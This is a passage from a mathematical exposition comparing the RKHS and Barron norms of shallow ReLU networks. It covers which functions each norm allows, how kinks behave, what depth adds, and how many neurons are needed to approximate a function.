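Suppose we want the function of smallest norm that fits n examples, exactly or with a penalty. This reduces to a finite problem for both norms, but the two problems are very different.

With the RKHS norm, the solution has the form c₁k(x₁, x) + … + cₙk(xₙ, x), so only the n coefficients are unknown. With squared loss, they can be found by solving a linear system. The solution's density over neurons is c₁σ(v·z₁) + … + cₙσ(v·zₙ), which is spread over large parts of the sphere, so it corresponds to a network with infinitely many neurons.

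For the Barron norm, Bach shows that some optimal function is a network with at most n neurons. Collect a neuron's outputs on the n inputs into a vector in Rⁿ. If a function has a measure of total variation D, its output vector is D times a weighted average of such neuron vectors and their negatives. When D is as small as possible, this average lies on the boundary of the set of all such averages, since otherwise a smaller D would be enough. A boundary point lies on a face of dimension at most n − 1, so by Carathéodory's theorem, n of the vectors are enough to produce it.

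The theorem doesn't specify which n neurons to use. Their directions depend on the outputs as well as the inputs, and finding them requires searching the whole sphere.

With a single example (x₁, y₁) and y₁ > 0 we can solve both problems by hand. The largest output that a neuron of length one can have at x₁ is ‖z₁‖, and only the direction z₁/‖z₁‖ reaches it. The cheapest measure therefore puts a mass of y₁/‖z₁‖ there, and the Barron solution is the one-neuron network

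f(x) = y₁σ(z₁·z)/‖z₁‖².

The RKHS solution is y₁k(x₁, x)/k(x₁, x₁). Its norm is y₁/√k(x₁, x₁) = y₁√(2(d + 1))/‖z₁‖, which is √(2(d + 1)) times the Barron norm of the other solution, or about 6.5 times for d = 20. Even here, the RKHS norm is larger because the RKHS solution puts weight on many neurons that point well away from z₁ and respond weakly to it.

### One norm under several names

The literature has at least five names for these quantities. Three of them stand for the same norm, once one allows for scaling:

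| Name | What it measures | Relation to ‖f‖_B for the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| F1 norm | Smallest total variation over neuron directions | The same |
| Variation norm | Smallest c for which f/c is a limit of networks whose output weights have absolute values summing to at most 1 | The same if the neurons have the same scaling |
| Barron norm | Smallest average of \|a\|‖w‖ | The same if w is measured in the same way |
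| Radon-based seminorm | Smallest total variation when biases are free | Comparable on bounded sets, after adding a suitable affine function |
| Spectral Barron norm | Weighted integral of the Fourier transform | With squared frequencies, an upper bound up to a constant |

Siegel and Xu (2021) clarify most of these relations in *Characterization of the Variation Spaces Corresponding to Shallow Neural Networks*. They define the variation norm, as in the table, for an arbitrary collection of functions, which they call a dictionary. If the dictionary is compact, this norm equals the smallest total variation of a measure over the dictionary that represents the function. For ReLU neurons on a bounded region, it matches the Barron norm of E and colleagues up to the factor of order √d that comes from measuring the input weights differently. The names are now often used interchangeably. *Error bounds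 in Sobolev norms for approximations with norm constrained ReLU neural networks* (2026), for example, refers to "the variation space, also known as the Barron space".

#### When biases are free

The Radon-based seminorm does not penalize the bias. *Function and derivative approximation by shallow neural networks* (2024) notes that it corresponds to a penalty such as ½ Σ (a² + ‖w‖²), where w now denotes the input weights without the bias. Weight decay applies this penalty when the biases are exempt. The name comes from the Radon transform, which maps a function to its integrals over hyperplanes. After a suitable number of derivatives, this transform turns each ReLU neuron into a point mass at the hyperplane where the neuron has its kink, so the total absolute mass is the total size of the kinks. In one dimension, this is the integral of |f″|.

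It is only a seminorm because it is zero for some nonzero functions. The version that counts only kinks is zero for every affine function. Siegel and Xu prove that on a bounded region this version equals, up to constants that don't depend on dimension, the smallest variation norm obtainable by adding an affine function to f. Adding the mean-square size of f to the seminorm recovers the full variation norm, but only up to constants that depend on dimension.

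Charging for the bias can change which function wins. Take the four points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). Both of these networks pass through all of them:

- σ(x − 1) + σ(x − 2), with two kinks;
- 2σ(x − 1.5), with one.

The slope rises from 0 to 2 in both networks, so their norms are equal when the biases are left out. With the bias included, the neuron σ(x − t) has input weights of length √(1 + t²). The first network then has norm √2 + √5, or about 3.65, and the second has norm 2√3.25, or about 3.61. Because √(1 + t²) curves upwards, merging two kinks of the same sign into one at their average position lowers the norm. *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* (2023) proves that in one dimension this weight makes the minimum-norm interpolator unique and favours interpolators with few kinks. Its conclusion calls the same characterization in higher dimensions "very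 challenging".

#### The spectral norm

The spectral Barron norm is the odd one out. For a function f on a bounded region, extend f to all of R^d, take the Fourier transform f̂ of the extension, and compute

∫ (1 + ‖ξ‖)^s |f̂(ξ)| dξ.

The norm of order s is the infimum over all extensions. Siegel and Xu show that it is also exactly a variation norm, but with a dictionary of waves instead of neurons. Each wave is divided by (1 + ‖ξ‖)^s, so high frequencies add more to the norm. *The Barron-Lipschitz Energy Gap and Depth Separation Phenomena in Scientific Machine Learning* (2026) notes that some authors call the space built from neurons "representational Barron space" to distinguish it from this spectral one.

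The triangle function 1 − |x| on [−1, 1] equals σ(1) − σ(x) − σ(−x), which uses three neurons of length one, so its Barron norm is at most 3. However, its spectral norm is infinite even for s = 1, as Wu (2023) proves in *Embedding Inequalities for Barron-Type Spaces*. If the integral in the spectral norm were finite for some extension of the function, we could differentiate the Fourier formula for f under the integral sign, and the derivative would be continuous. But the derivative of the triangle function jumps from 1 to −1 at zero.

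The same argument applies to nearly every network. E and Wojtowytsch observe that a finite sum of ReLU neurons is either linear or has a kink, so the order-2 norm, which bounds the Barron norm, is infinite for every finite ReLU network with a kink inside the region. Although a small order-2 norm proves that a function's Barron norm is small, an infinite one doesn't determine whether the Barron norm is small or large.

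Wu also measures how far apart the two kinds of norm are. For every δ between 0 and 1, up to constants that don't depend on the dimension,

δ · (spectral norm of order 1 − δ) ≲ ‖f‖_B ≲ (spectral norm of order 2).

The lower bound comes from the Fourier transform of a single neuron. If a neuron is cut off smoothly outside the region, its transform falls like 1/ξ² along the neuron's direction. Weighting the transform by |ξ|^(1−δ) gives the integral of 1/|ξ|^(1+δ), which is of order 1/δ. Weighting it by |ξ| gives the integral of 1/|ξ|, which diverges, so δ cannot be zero, as the triangle function confirms. The order 2 in the upper bound cannot be lowered either, because for any s below 2, some function with a finite spectral norm of order s lies outside the Barron space, a result Wu cites from Caragea, Petersen and Voigtlaender.

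## Which functions are cheap, expensive or impossible under each norm?

In one dimension we can compute both norms from the second derivative. As Taylor's theorem showed earlier, a function f on [0, 1] is the sum of an affine part and the integral ∫₀¹ f″(b)σ(x − b) db, so f″(b) is the coefficient of the neuron with its kink at b. The affine part has a finite norm in both spaces, and we leave it out for now. If we count every neuron equally whatever its bias, the Barron norm of f is ∫|f″|. The RKHS norm, for kinks spread uniformly over the interval, is (∫|f″|²)^(1/2). Including the bias would multiply a neuron's contribution by √(1 + b²), which is at most √2 ≈ 1.41 here.

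Welper (2026), in *Barron Approximation and locally optimal weight densities for shallow neural networks*, uses the functions |x − 1/2|^α to show how far the two costs can differ. Welper's norm also weights each neuron by its size on the data. Without that weighting, the costs are:

| α | Barron cost | RKHS cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.6 | 2.11 | 2.83 |
| 1.51 | 2.12 | 7.65 |
| 1.25 | 2.10 | infinite |
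| 1 | 2.00 | infinite |

For α = 1.25 the second derivative is 0.3125|x − 1/2|^(−0.75). It blows up at the midpoint, but slowly enough that its integral is finite, at 2.5 × (1/2)^0.25 ≈ 2.10. The integral of its square diverges because the square grows like |x − 1/2|^(−1.5) near the midpoint. The integral of the square also diverges for every other α up to 1.5.

The Barron norm is the total change in slope. In every row the slope rises from about −1 to about 1, so the Barron norm barely changes. The RKHS norm also depends on how abruptly the slope changes. As the previous section showed, the Barron norm is the RKHS norm for the best choice of distribution. Here the best distribution places kinks in proportion to |f″|. For α = 1.25, it puts 38% of the kinks within 0.01 of the midpoint.

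Rapidly oscillating functions have large norms in both spaces. For sin(2πkx), the Barron norm is 8πk², or about 25k², and the RKHS norm is about 28k². The two values are close because the wave needs kinks in similar amounts everywhere, which suits a uniform distribution.

Some functions are too rough to have a finite norm of either kind. E and Wojtowytsch show that the Barron space on [0, 1] consists exactly of the functions whose slope has bounded variation, meaning that the slope's total rise and fall is finite. The function x² sin(1/x) is Lipschitz because its slope is bounded, but it is not in the Barron space because its slope swings between about −1 and 1 infinitely often as x approaches 0.

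### The whole line

On the whole real line, the slopes far to the left and right also matter. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, proved that when biases and an added constant are free, the smallest total variation that represents f is exactly

max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

To see why, consider the two neurons with a kink at b: σ(x − b), which faces right, and σ(b − x), which faces left. Let r(b) and l(b) be the amounts of each in f. The second derivative of either neuron is a unit point mass at b, so r + l = f″. Far to the right, only the right-facing neurons are active, so the slope of f is ∫r. Far to the left, only the left-facing neurons are active, so the slope is −∫l. The two slopes therefore add up to ∫(r − l).

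The contribution to the norm at b is |r| + |l|, which equals the larger of |r + l| and |r − l|. The value of |r + l| is fixed at |f″|, but we can choose r − l freely as long as its integral has the required value. If that integral is at most ∫|f″| in absolute value, we can keep |r − l| at or below |f″| everywhere, so the norm is ∫|f″| and the slopes at infinity add nothing. If it is larger, the norm is the absolute value of the integral.

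For example, |x| has norm 2 because its slope changes by 2 and its slopes at infinity add up to 0. The function x has no kink but also has norm 2, since its slopes at infinity add up to 2. The function 3x + |x| has slopes 2 and 4, which add up to 6, so its norm is 6 even though its slope changes by only 2.

If a function's slope rises from 0 to 2 without ever falling, its norm is the same whether the slope rises at one point or gradually. Many functions through a given set of points can therefore share the smallest norm. Joining neighbouring points by straight lines, with suitable slopes beyond the two end points, always achieves this minimum. Savarese and colleagues trained networks of 20 and 100 neurons on the same ten points with a small weight penalty. Both reached the minimum norm of 4.35 but computed visibly different functions. Minimizing ∫|f″|² instead gives a single solution, the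 natural cubic spline, which rounds off the corners.

Including the bias in the norm makes a bigger difference on the whole line than on an interval, because biases can now be large. For example, (1 + x²)^(1/4) grows like √|x|, and its slope has total variation of about 1.24, so its norm is small when biases are left out. When they are included, the norm contains the term ∫√(1 + b²)|f″(b)| db, which diverges. E and Wojtowytsch prove more generally that every Barron function on R^d is the sum of a bounded function and one that scales in proportion to distance from the origin, so growth at any rate in between is impossible.

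### Hyperplanes instead of points

From here on, w is a unit vector in R^d that does not include the bias, and the neuron σ(w·x − b) has its kink along the hyperplane w·x = b. We keep the biases and the affine part free unless stated otherwise.

Savarese and colleagues conjectured that the norm in higher dimensions would again involve second derivatives, through the Hessian matrix. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Soudry and colleagues, 2019) derives a formula that instead takes d + 1 derivatives of integrals of f over hyperplanes.

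The derivation starts from the Laplacian Δf, the sum of the second derivatives along the axes. For one neuron it is zero away from the kink and puts a unit of mass on each unit of area of the hyperplane. If a network spreads its neurons with density α(w, b), then Δf(x) collects the density of every hyperplane through x:

Δf(x) = ∫ α(w, w·x) dw.

When d = 1, a hyperplane is a point, so Δf gives the density directly. In higher dimensions, infinitely many hyperplanes pass through x, and we have to separate their contributions. We can do this with the same mathematics that medical scanners use to reconstruct an image from X-rays taken along many lines.

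To find the cost of f, we fix a direction w, cut space into parallel slices perpendicular to it and integrate f over each slice. These integrals are the Radon transform Rf(w, b), which for a fixed w depends only on the position b. We differentiate it d + 1 times in b, integrate its absolute value over b, and then add up over all directions:

cost of f = γ_d ∫∫ |∂_b^(d+1) Rf(w, b)| db dw, with γ_d = 1/(2(2π)^(d−1)).

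For d = 1, there are two directions and γ₁ = 1/2, so the formula reduces to ∫|f″|. Integrating over slices smooths a function, which partly offsets the large number of derivatives.

The formula holds as written when d is odd and f is integrable and smooth enough. Even dimensions need fractional derivatives. For functions with kinks, Ongie and colleagues define the norm indirectly, by integrating f against smooth test functions. For a finite network with distinct kinks, this definition gives the sum of the absolute output weights. When the network only has to match f on a bounded region, *Tighter Sparse Approximation Bounds for ReLU Neural Networks* counts only the hyperplanes that cross that region. It also cites work by Parhi and Nowak that uses the norm over all of R^d as a penalty when fitting data.

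If the norm also penalizes the affine part, it depends on the slope at infinity again. Let g be the average gradient of f over very large spheres. Ongie and colleagues show that the norm is at least the larger of the formula's value and 2‖g‖, and at most their sum. In one dimension it always equals the lower bound. In two dimensions, |x₁| + x₂ reaches the upper bound of 4, with 2 from the kink and 2 from the slope. The neurons that make the kink all point along the first axis, so they cannot help produce a slope along the second.

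### How much smoothness is enough?

The RKHS norm squares the density instead of taking its absolute value. For functions that vanish outside a fixed ball, with d odd, we can therefore square ∂_b^(d+1) Rf in the formula and get the RKHS norm up to constants that depend on d. The squares let us use the Fourier transform. For fixed w, the Fourier transform of Rf(w, b) in b is the Fourier transform of f along the line through the origin in direction w. Differentiating d + 1 times and squaring multiplies |f̂(ξ)|² by ‖ξ‖^(2d+2). Changing from polar to ordinary coordinates divides by ‖ξ‖^(d−1). So ‖f‖_H² is comparable to

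∫ ‖ξ‖^(d+3) |f̂(ξ)|² dξ.

This integral is finite when f has (d + 3)/2 square-integrable derivatives, where a half derivative means multiplying f̂ by ‖ξ‖^(1/2). For d = 1 this is two derivatives, as before.

Bach proves a corresponding theorem for functions on a ball, in both odd and even dimensions. The RKHS norm is finite if all derivatives up to order (d + 3)/2, rounded up, are bounded. Two derivatives are enough for d = 1, and twelve for d = 20. This requirement is nearly tight. On the sphere, Bach constructs functions that have almost this many bounded derivatives but lie outside the RKHS, including one with eleven for d = 20.

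The Barron norm is never larger than the RKHS norm, so the same smoothness also guarantees a finite Barron norm. But a finite norm can be very large, and the constant in Bach's bound depends on d in an unspecified way.

Bach also bounds the norm needed to approximate a function known only to be bounded and Lipschitz. Up to constants and logarithms, an RKHS norm of at most ε^(−(d+1)/2) is enough for an error of ε. For ε = 0.1, this bound is 10 in one dimension and about 30 billion in twenty. For some functions, the exponent must grow in proportion to d under the RKHS norm. If we know only that a target is Lipschitz, we have no useful bound on either norm in high dimension.

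### Linear functions and functions of a few projections

The Barron norm is much smaller than the RKHS norm when the target depends on only a few directions in the input. Linear functions are the simplest case. Since w·x = σ(w·x) − σ(−w·x), two neurons suffice and the Barron norm is at most 2. Bach finds that the RKHS norm is of order √d. Over all of R^d it is exactly 2√(d + 1), the same as for the constant function 1. The RKHS norm is larger because functions in the RKHS are built from neurons in all directions, most of them nearly perpendicular to w.

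The difference is far larger than a factor of √d for ridge functions f(x) = φ(w·x), which vary only along the direction w. Suppose we have written φ as an integral of neurons σ(t − b) and σ(b − t). Substituting t = w·x turns each into a neuron in d dimensions with the same weight and bias. The total variation doesn't change, so for every d the Barron norm of f is at most that of φ on the interval that w·x covers.

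The substitution fails for the RKHS norm. All the new neurons have directions on a single circle, in the plane spanned by w and the bias axis. For d ≥ 2, a circle has probability zero under the uniform distribution on the sphere, so the measure has no density. If φ is smooth, a different measure can represent f, but the RKHS norm is large. Bach's examples of functions that have nearly enough derivatives but lie outside the RKHS are ridge functions, so depending on a single direction doesn't reduce the smoothness needed to be in the RKHS.

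For cos(k w·x) on the unit ball with d = 20 and k large, doubling k multiplies the Barron norm by about 4, because the second derivative of cos(kt) is of order k². By the Fourier formula above, the RKHS norm grows like k^((d+3)/2), so doubling k multiplies it by about 2,900. In one dimension, the two norms of a wave were nearly equal.

The same reasoning covers multi-index functions, which are functions of s projections, f(x) = Φ(Wᵀx), where W has s columns. Bach applies the s-dimensional results to Φ, so the number of derivatives required is about s/2 instead of d/2, and the constant depends on s but not on d. In 20 dimensions, three bounded derivatives guarantee a finite Barron norm for a function of two projections, compared with twelve for a general function. The projections don't have to be known in advance, because the norm is a minimum over all measures, including those concentrated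 on the right directions.

Sums of such functions also have small Barron norm. The product x₁x₂ is half the difference between ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² and ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)². The integral given earlier for t² on [0, 1] has norm about 2.3 when the bias is included. On [−1, 1] we need neurons facing both ways, which doubles this to about 4.6. Each square contributes half of that, so the Barron norm of x₁x₂ is at most about 4.6 in any dimension. The same argument bounds the norm of any quadratic form xᵀAx, for a symmetric matrix A, by 4.6 times the sum of the absolute values of the eigenvalues of A. For ‖x‖² this bound is 4.6d, which grows only linearly with the dimension. The parity of k bits depends only on their sum, so it too is a ridge function.

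### Kinks have to be flat

The Barron space tolerates kinks that the RKHS does not, but only if they are flat. E and Wojtowytsch prove this by looking at how the derivative of f jumps. If we move through a point x in direction u, the slope changes at x by

∫ |w·u| dμ,

taken over the neurons whose hyperplanes pass through x. All other neurons are linear near x and contribute nothing.

The rest of the proof uses the fact that μ has finite total variation:

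1. At most countably many single neurons carry weight of their own, since otherwise the total would be infinite. Set them aside.
2. Among the neurons that remain, at most countably many circles of directions carry weight. Two different circles share at most two points, and no single point carries weight any more.
3. Continue with spheres of higher dimension, up to dimension d − 1. The weight left over produces a function with a continuous derivative.

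Induction on the dimension shows that each piece we set aside splits into a smooth part and parts whose kinks lie on flat sets. For example, a single neuron has its kink on a hyperplane, while neurons whose directions form a circle can combine to give √(x₁² + x₂²), which is smooth except where x₁ = x₂ = 0. The points where a Barron function fails to be differentiable therefore lie in a countable union of points, lines, planes and their higher-dimensional analogues.

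This rules out the distance from x to the unit sphere, |‖x‖ − 1|, for every d ≥ 2, because it has a kink at every point of the sphere. Each flat set of dimension below d meets the sphere in a set of zero area, so countably many such sets cannot cover the sphere. The distance to the unit ball, σ(‖x‖ − 1), is impossible for the same reason.

The function ‖x‖, whose only kink is at the origin, belongs to the Barron space. We get it by spreading weight evenly over all neurons without a bias. The total weight needed is close to √(2πd); for d = 20 it is about 11.1. The RKHS norm of ‖x‖ is infinite, because neurons without a bias have probability zero under the uniform distribution.

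A Barron function's kinks also cannot stop partway along a line or hyperplane. The function σ(x₁)σ(x₂) has kinks along two half-lines that meet at the origin, but a Barron function with those kinks would have to continue them along the full lines. The product of two Barron functions can therefore lie outside the space when d ≥ 2, although on the interval [0, 1] such products always stay inside. Similarly, max(x₁, …, x_d) is not a Barron function for d ≥ 3, because two of its linear pieces meet only where their common value exceeds all the other coordinates, which is only part of a hyperplane.

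E and Wojtowytsch show that a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse turns every Barron function into a Barron function only if the change is affine. Any other such change, even a slight one, bends the kink of some neuron, so the result is no longer a Barron function.

Smoothing a curved kink can make the Barron norm finite, but the norm then depends on how sharp the smoothed kink is. For example, the Barron norms of smooth approximations to |‖x‖ − 1| must grow without bound as the approximations converge to it. If the norms stayed bounded, the compactness argument for measures on the sphere would imply that |‖x‖ − 1| is in the Barron space, which it is not.

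### Radial bumps

A bump that depends only on ‖x‖ can have a finite or infinite norm, depending on how smooth it is. For odd d ≥ 3, Ongie and colleagues study the function that equals (1 − ‖x‖²)^k inside the unit ball and 0 outside. A larger k makes the function smoother at the unit sphere. They show that the norm is finite exactly when k ≥ (d + 1)/2.

The Radon formula explains this threshold and gives one for the RKHS. A slice at distance |b| from the centre is a ball of dimension d − 1 and radius √(1 − b²), and integrating the bump over it gives a multiple of (1 − b²)^p with p = k + (d − 1)/2. The (d + 1)th derivative of this behaves like (1 − b)^(p−d−1) near b = 1, which has a finite integral when p > d. When p = d, the derivative includes point masses at b = ±1, whose total mass is also finite. So a finite Barron norm requires p ≥ d, or k ≥ (d + 1)/2. For a finite RKHS norm, the square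 of the derivative must be integrable, which requires p > d + 1/2, or k > (d + 2)/2.

In 21 dimensions, the smallest whole number k that works is therefore 11 for the Barron norm and 12 for the RKHS norm. The Barron norm removed the dependence on dimension for ridge functions, but here the two norms differ by only a single power, because the bump varies in every direction and no small set of neurons is especially suited to it.

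A smooth enough bump need not have a large norm, though. For k = (d + 5)/2, Ongie and colleagues bound the norm between d(d + 5) and 2d(d + 5), which for d = 21 is between 546 and 1,092. E and Wojtowytsch find a radial function with an even smaller norm, 1/√(1 + ‖x‖²), whose Barron norm is at most a constant times √d. They construct it by averaging the ridge functions exp(−(v·x)²/2) over random Gaussian vectors v. These ridge functions have small norms, so their average does too.

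Narrower bumps have larger norms. Replacing f(x) by f(x/ε) squeezes a bump into a ball of radius ε without changing its height, and multiplies its Barron norm by 1/ε in every dimension. In three dimensions, the bump with k = 2 has a Barron norm of about 46.3/ε. By the squared formula, the same scaling multiplies the RKHS norm by about ε^(−3/2), so at radius 0.01 the RKHS norm grows by about 10 times the factor for the Barron norm. Ongie and colleagues point out that penalizing narrow bumps is useful when fitting data, because otherwise the fit with the smallest norm could be a set of spikes on the data points.

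Let f(x) = exp(−1/(1 − ‖x‖²)) inside the unit ball and 0 outside. This bump has derivatives of all orders, and it has finite norm under Ongie and colleagues' definition in every odd dimension. For odd d ≥ 3, it also answers a question that E and Wojtowytsch listed as open, by showing that a nonzero Barron function can vanish outside a bounded set. Their norm includes the biases, while Ongie and colleagues' does not. But the Radon transform Rf is zero for every hyperplane that misses the ball, so all the kinks have |b| ≤ 1, and including the biases increases their contribution to the norm by a factor of at most √2.

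When d ≥ 2, a finite two-layer network that is zero outside a bounded set must be zero everywhere, because its kinks extend to infinity. Even with infinite width, a nonzero continuous piecewise linear function with bounded support rarely has finite norm. Ongie and colleagues prove that the norm is infinite whenever one of the boundaries between the function's linear pieces is not parallel to any other. Any function that does not meet this condition meets it after a slight perturbation. A second condition shows that the norm is also infinite for some symmetric functions, including the pyramid σ(1 − |x₁| − … − |x_d|).

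### What another layer adds

A network with one more layer of neurons can represent the pyramid exactly. In two dimensions, five neurons with small weights are enough. Four in the first hidden layer compute |x₁| and |x₂|, and one in the second computes σ(1 − |x₁| − |x₂|). Most earlier comparisons of shallow and deep networks counted neurons, and a shallow network could make up for its missing layer by being wider. This example compares norms instead, and no two-layer network of finite norm can represent the pyramid, however wide it is.

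Although the pyramid has infinite norm, two-layer networks can approximate it as closely as we like, with a norm that grows as the error shrinks. How fast the norm must grow determines how much the extra layer helps in practice, and Ongie and colleagues leave that question open.

E and Wojtowytsch describe more generally how the extra layer changes the shape of the kinks. If f is a Barron function and c a number, then |f(x) − c| is a three-layer network that can have a kink wherever f(x) = c. So the kinks of three-layer networks can follow the level sets of two-layer networks, which can be curved. For example, σ(x₂ − x₁²) has its kink along the parabola x₂ = x₁². On a bounded region, its first hidden layer only has to represent x₁², which has a small Barron norm there.

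Many of the impossible functions above are compositions of this kind:

- The distance to the unit sphere, |‖x‖ − 1|, applies two neurons to the Barron function ‖x‖.
- The product σ(x₁)σ(x₂) is a difference of squares of σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) and σ(x₁) − σ(x₂), divided by 4, and on a bounded interval squaring is a Barron function of one variable.
- The maximum of two numbers is max(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + σ(x₂ − x₁). Taking maxima in pairs, then maxima of the results, gives max(x₁, …, x_d) with about log₂ d hidden layers.

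Radial bumps benefit from a second hidden layer in the same way. With one hidden layer in 21 dimensions, (1 − ‖x‖²)^k needs k ≥ 11 to join smoothly enough at the sphere. With two hidden layers, the first can compute t = ‖x‖² with a norm proportional to d, and the second only has to apply the one-variable function σ(1 − t)^k, which is a single neuron when k = 1.

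## How many neurons does each space need?

A function with a finite Barron norm is an integral over neurons, and we can estimate an integral by sampling. Let μ be the cheapest measure for f, with total variation D = ‖f‖_B. We build a network of width m in two steps:

1. Draw m directions v₁, …, vₘ independently, with probabilities proportional to |μ|.
2. Give neuron j the output weight +D/m if μ is positive at vⱼ, and −D/m if μ is negative there.

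The average of ±Dσ(v·z) over the draws is ∫ σ(v·z) dμ(v) = f(x). The network's output at x is therefore the mean of m independent estimates of f(x). No single estimate exceeds D‖z‖ in absolute value, so the variance of the mean is at most D²‖z‖²/m. Averaging over inputs gives

expected squared error ≤ ‖f‖_B² · (average of ‖z‖²) / m.

At least one draw has an error no larger than the average, so a network with at most this error exists. In the unit ball, ‖z‖² is at most 2, and the dimension does not appear in the bound. Siegel and Xu (2021), in *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-Widths*, credit Maurey with the argument and Jones and Barron with the first bounds of this kind for networks. Barron bounded the squared error by (2rC)²/m, where r is the radius of a ball containing the inputs and C is the Fourier integral.

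On the unit cube, ‖z‖² can be as large as d + 1. E and colleagues avoid this factor by measuring input weights by the sum of their absolute values, so that a neuron of size one never outputs more than 1 on the cube. The error bound can then depend on the dimension only through the norm ‖f‖_B. They prove that some network with m neurons has squared error at most 3‖f‖_B²/m and path norm at most 2‖f‖_B. For a target of norm 10 and an error of 0.1, 3 × 10²/0.1² = 30,000 neurons are therefore enough in any dimension.

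The factor of 3 arises because their proof needs a single draw of neurons with both a small error and a small path norm. The sampled neurons can differ in size, so the path norm is random too. By Markov's inequality, the squared error exceeds three times its mean with probability at most 1/3, and the path norm exceeds twice its mean with probability at most 1/2. These probabilities add up to less than 1, so some draw stays within both bounds. In the scheme above, every draw has path norm exactly D, so only the error needs to be bounded. The constant then drops to 1, and the example needs 10,000 neurons.

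### What bounded weights cannot reach

Conversely, by the inverse theorem of E and colleagues, networks with bounded path norm can converge only to functions in the Barron space. Networks can still approach a continuous function outside the space, such as |‖x‖ − 1|, but their path norms must grow without bound as the error goes to zero.

How fast must the weights grow? E and Wojtowytsch (2020), in *Kolmogorov Width Decay and Poor Approximators in Machine Learning*, answer this for the worst Lipschitz function. Their argument compares averages over n sample points:

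- We can choose n points in the unit cube so that, for every function of Barron norm at most t, the average over the points is within a constant times t/√n of the integral.
- The distance from x to the nearest of these points is a Lipschitz function. It is zero at all n points, but its integral is of order n^(−1/d).

A function of Barron norm t can therefore be close to this distance function everywhere only if t/√n is at least comparable to n^(−1/d). Choosing n to balance the two terms shows that the error is at least of order t^(−2/(d−2)). E and Wojtowytsch get the same exponent for mean-square error by averaging over small balls instead of evaluating at single points.

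For d = 20 the error falls no faster than t^(−1/9), so halving the error multiplies the norm by at least 512. An error of 0.1 requires a norm of about a billion, ignoring constants. Bach's upper bound from the previous section was about 30 billion, so it was fairly tight. E and Wojtowytsch also prove that a single Lipschitz function can be this hard to approximate at infinitely many levels of accuracy, but their proof gives no explicit example.

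### Doing better than sampling

Independent sampling uses more neurons than necessary. For example, x² = 2∫₀¹ σ(x − t) dt on [0, 1]. If we draw 100 kink positions t independently and uniformly and give each neuron output weight 0.02, the root-mean-square error is about 0.037. If we instead space the 100 kinks evenly and choose the output weights so that the network joins points on the curve, the error is about 0.000018. The error is larger with random kinks because they clump together and leave gaps.

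In higher dimensions the gain is smaller. The best rate for the ReLU is

error ≤ C(d) · ‖f‖_B · m^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)),

which is m^(−2) for d = 1 and approaches the sampling rate m^(−1/2) as d grows.

This rate came out of geometry. A zonotope is a sum of line segments: it contains every point that we can reach by adding one point from each segment. Two segments in the plane make a parallelogram. A zonoid is a limit of zonotopes, and a ball is an example. If the segments run from −cᵢvᵢ to cᵢvᵢ, the zonotope extends a distance

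c₁|v₁·z| + … + cₘ|vₘ·z|

in the direction of a unit vector z. This is a network with the absolute value as its activation. For a zonoid the sum becomes an integral ∫ |v·z| dμ(v). Approximating a zonoid by a sum of m segments is therefore the same problem as approximating an integral over neurons by m of them. The ReLU fits in because σ(u) = u/2 + |u|/2 and the linear part costs at most two extra neurons. Negative weights we can treat separately.

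Geometers also studied this problem because, for the ball, it is equivalent to asking how many projections are needed to estimate a convex body's surface area. Matoušek had nearly settled the general problem, and Bach applied the result to ReLU networks. In *Optimal Approximation of Zonoids and Uniform Approximation by Shallow Neural Networks*, Siegel (2023) removed the logarithmic factor that remained for d = 2 and d = 3. Siegel's bound controls the largest error over the unit ball, not only the mean-square error, and the absolute values of the output weights sum to at most ‖f‖_B. The gradient also converges, at the slower rate m^(−1/2 − 1/(2d)).

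For mean-square error, an argument by Siegel and Xu shows where the 3/(2d) comes from:

1. Cut the sphere of directions into about m cells of diameter h. The sphere has dimension d, so h is of order m^(−1/d).
2. In each cell, replace every neuron by an interpolation between a few fixed neurons. At a given input, σ(v·z) is linear in v unless the kink crosses that input as v moves through the cell. The interpolation is therefore exact except in a strip of width about h around the kink, where it is off by about h.
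3. The mean-square size of what is left over is (h² · h)^(1/2) = h^(3/2). Sample only this remainder, with m draws.

Sampling divides the remainder by √m, so the error is of order m^(−1/2) · h^(3/2) = m^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)). The number of neurons is m times a constant that depends on d.

No choice of neurons improves the exponent. To prove this, Siegel and Xu construct a large family of nearly orthogonal ridge functions in the Barron ball (the functions of norm at most 1). Because these functions are far apart, covering the ball with 2^m smaller balls requires a radius of order m^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)). Networks with m neurons and bounded weights take only about m log m bits to describe, so they cannot approximate the whole ball at a faster power of m. Siegel extends the lower bound to unrestricted weights, with log m factors that nobody has yet removed. Siegel and Xu also show that no method with m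 parameters, whether or not it uses a network, has a better exponent on this ball if the parameters must depend continuously on the target.

The same count separates the Barron norm from the spectral norm of order 2. Functions with spectral norm at most 1 need a radius of only m^(−1/2 − 2/d), up to logarithmic factors, so they form a smaller class that is easier to approximate.

### Does the shape of the domain matter?

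For the Barron norm, the optimal approximation exponent does not depend on the shape of a convex domain. Yang and Shi (2026) note in *Boundary Geometry Determines Optimal Shallow ReLU Approximation under Weighted Coefficient Constraints* that it is 1/2 + 3/(2d) on every convex body of dimension two or more. Shape does matter if we change the norm to give less weight to neurons that are active only on a small part of the domain.

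Yang and Shi charge a neuron its largest value on the domain times θ^η, where θ is the fraction of the domain on which it is active. A larger η means a bigger discount for neurons that cut off a small cap near the boundary. With d = 3, η = 2/5 and mean-square error, the optimal rates are:

| Domain | Error | Neurons for an error of 0.01, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Cube | m^(−1) | 100 |
| Circular cylinder | m^(−4/5) | 320 |
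| Ball | m^(−7/10) | 720 |

A round boundary has room for many separate small caps. Because of the discount, a target can put a large weight on a neuron in each cap, and the approximating network then needs neurons for each one. On a cube, the number of such caps grows much more slowly as they shrink. One curved patch is enough to lower the exponent, so a half-ball has the same rate as a ball. For small discounts, the shape has no effect. In three dimensions, the ball keeps the rate m^(−1) up to η = 1/4, and the cylinder up to η = 1/3.

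Their upper bounds also apply to shrinking an existing network. We can keep m of its neurons and adjust their output weights without raising the total charge. The resulting error depends on that charge but not on the original width. Yang and Shi leave open how much computation it takes to find those neurons.

### Drawing neurons from another distribution

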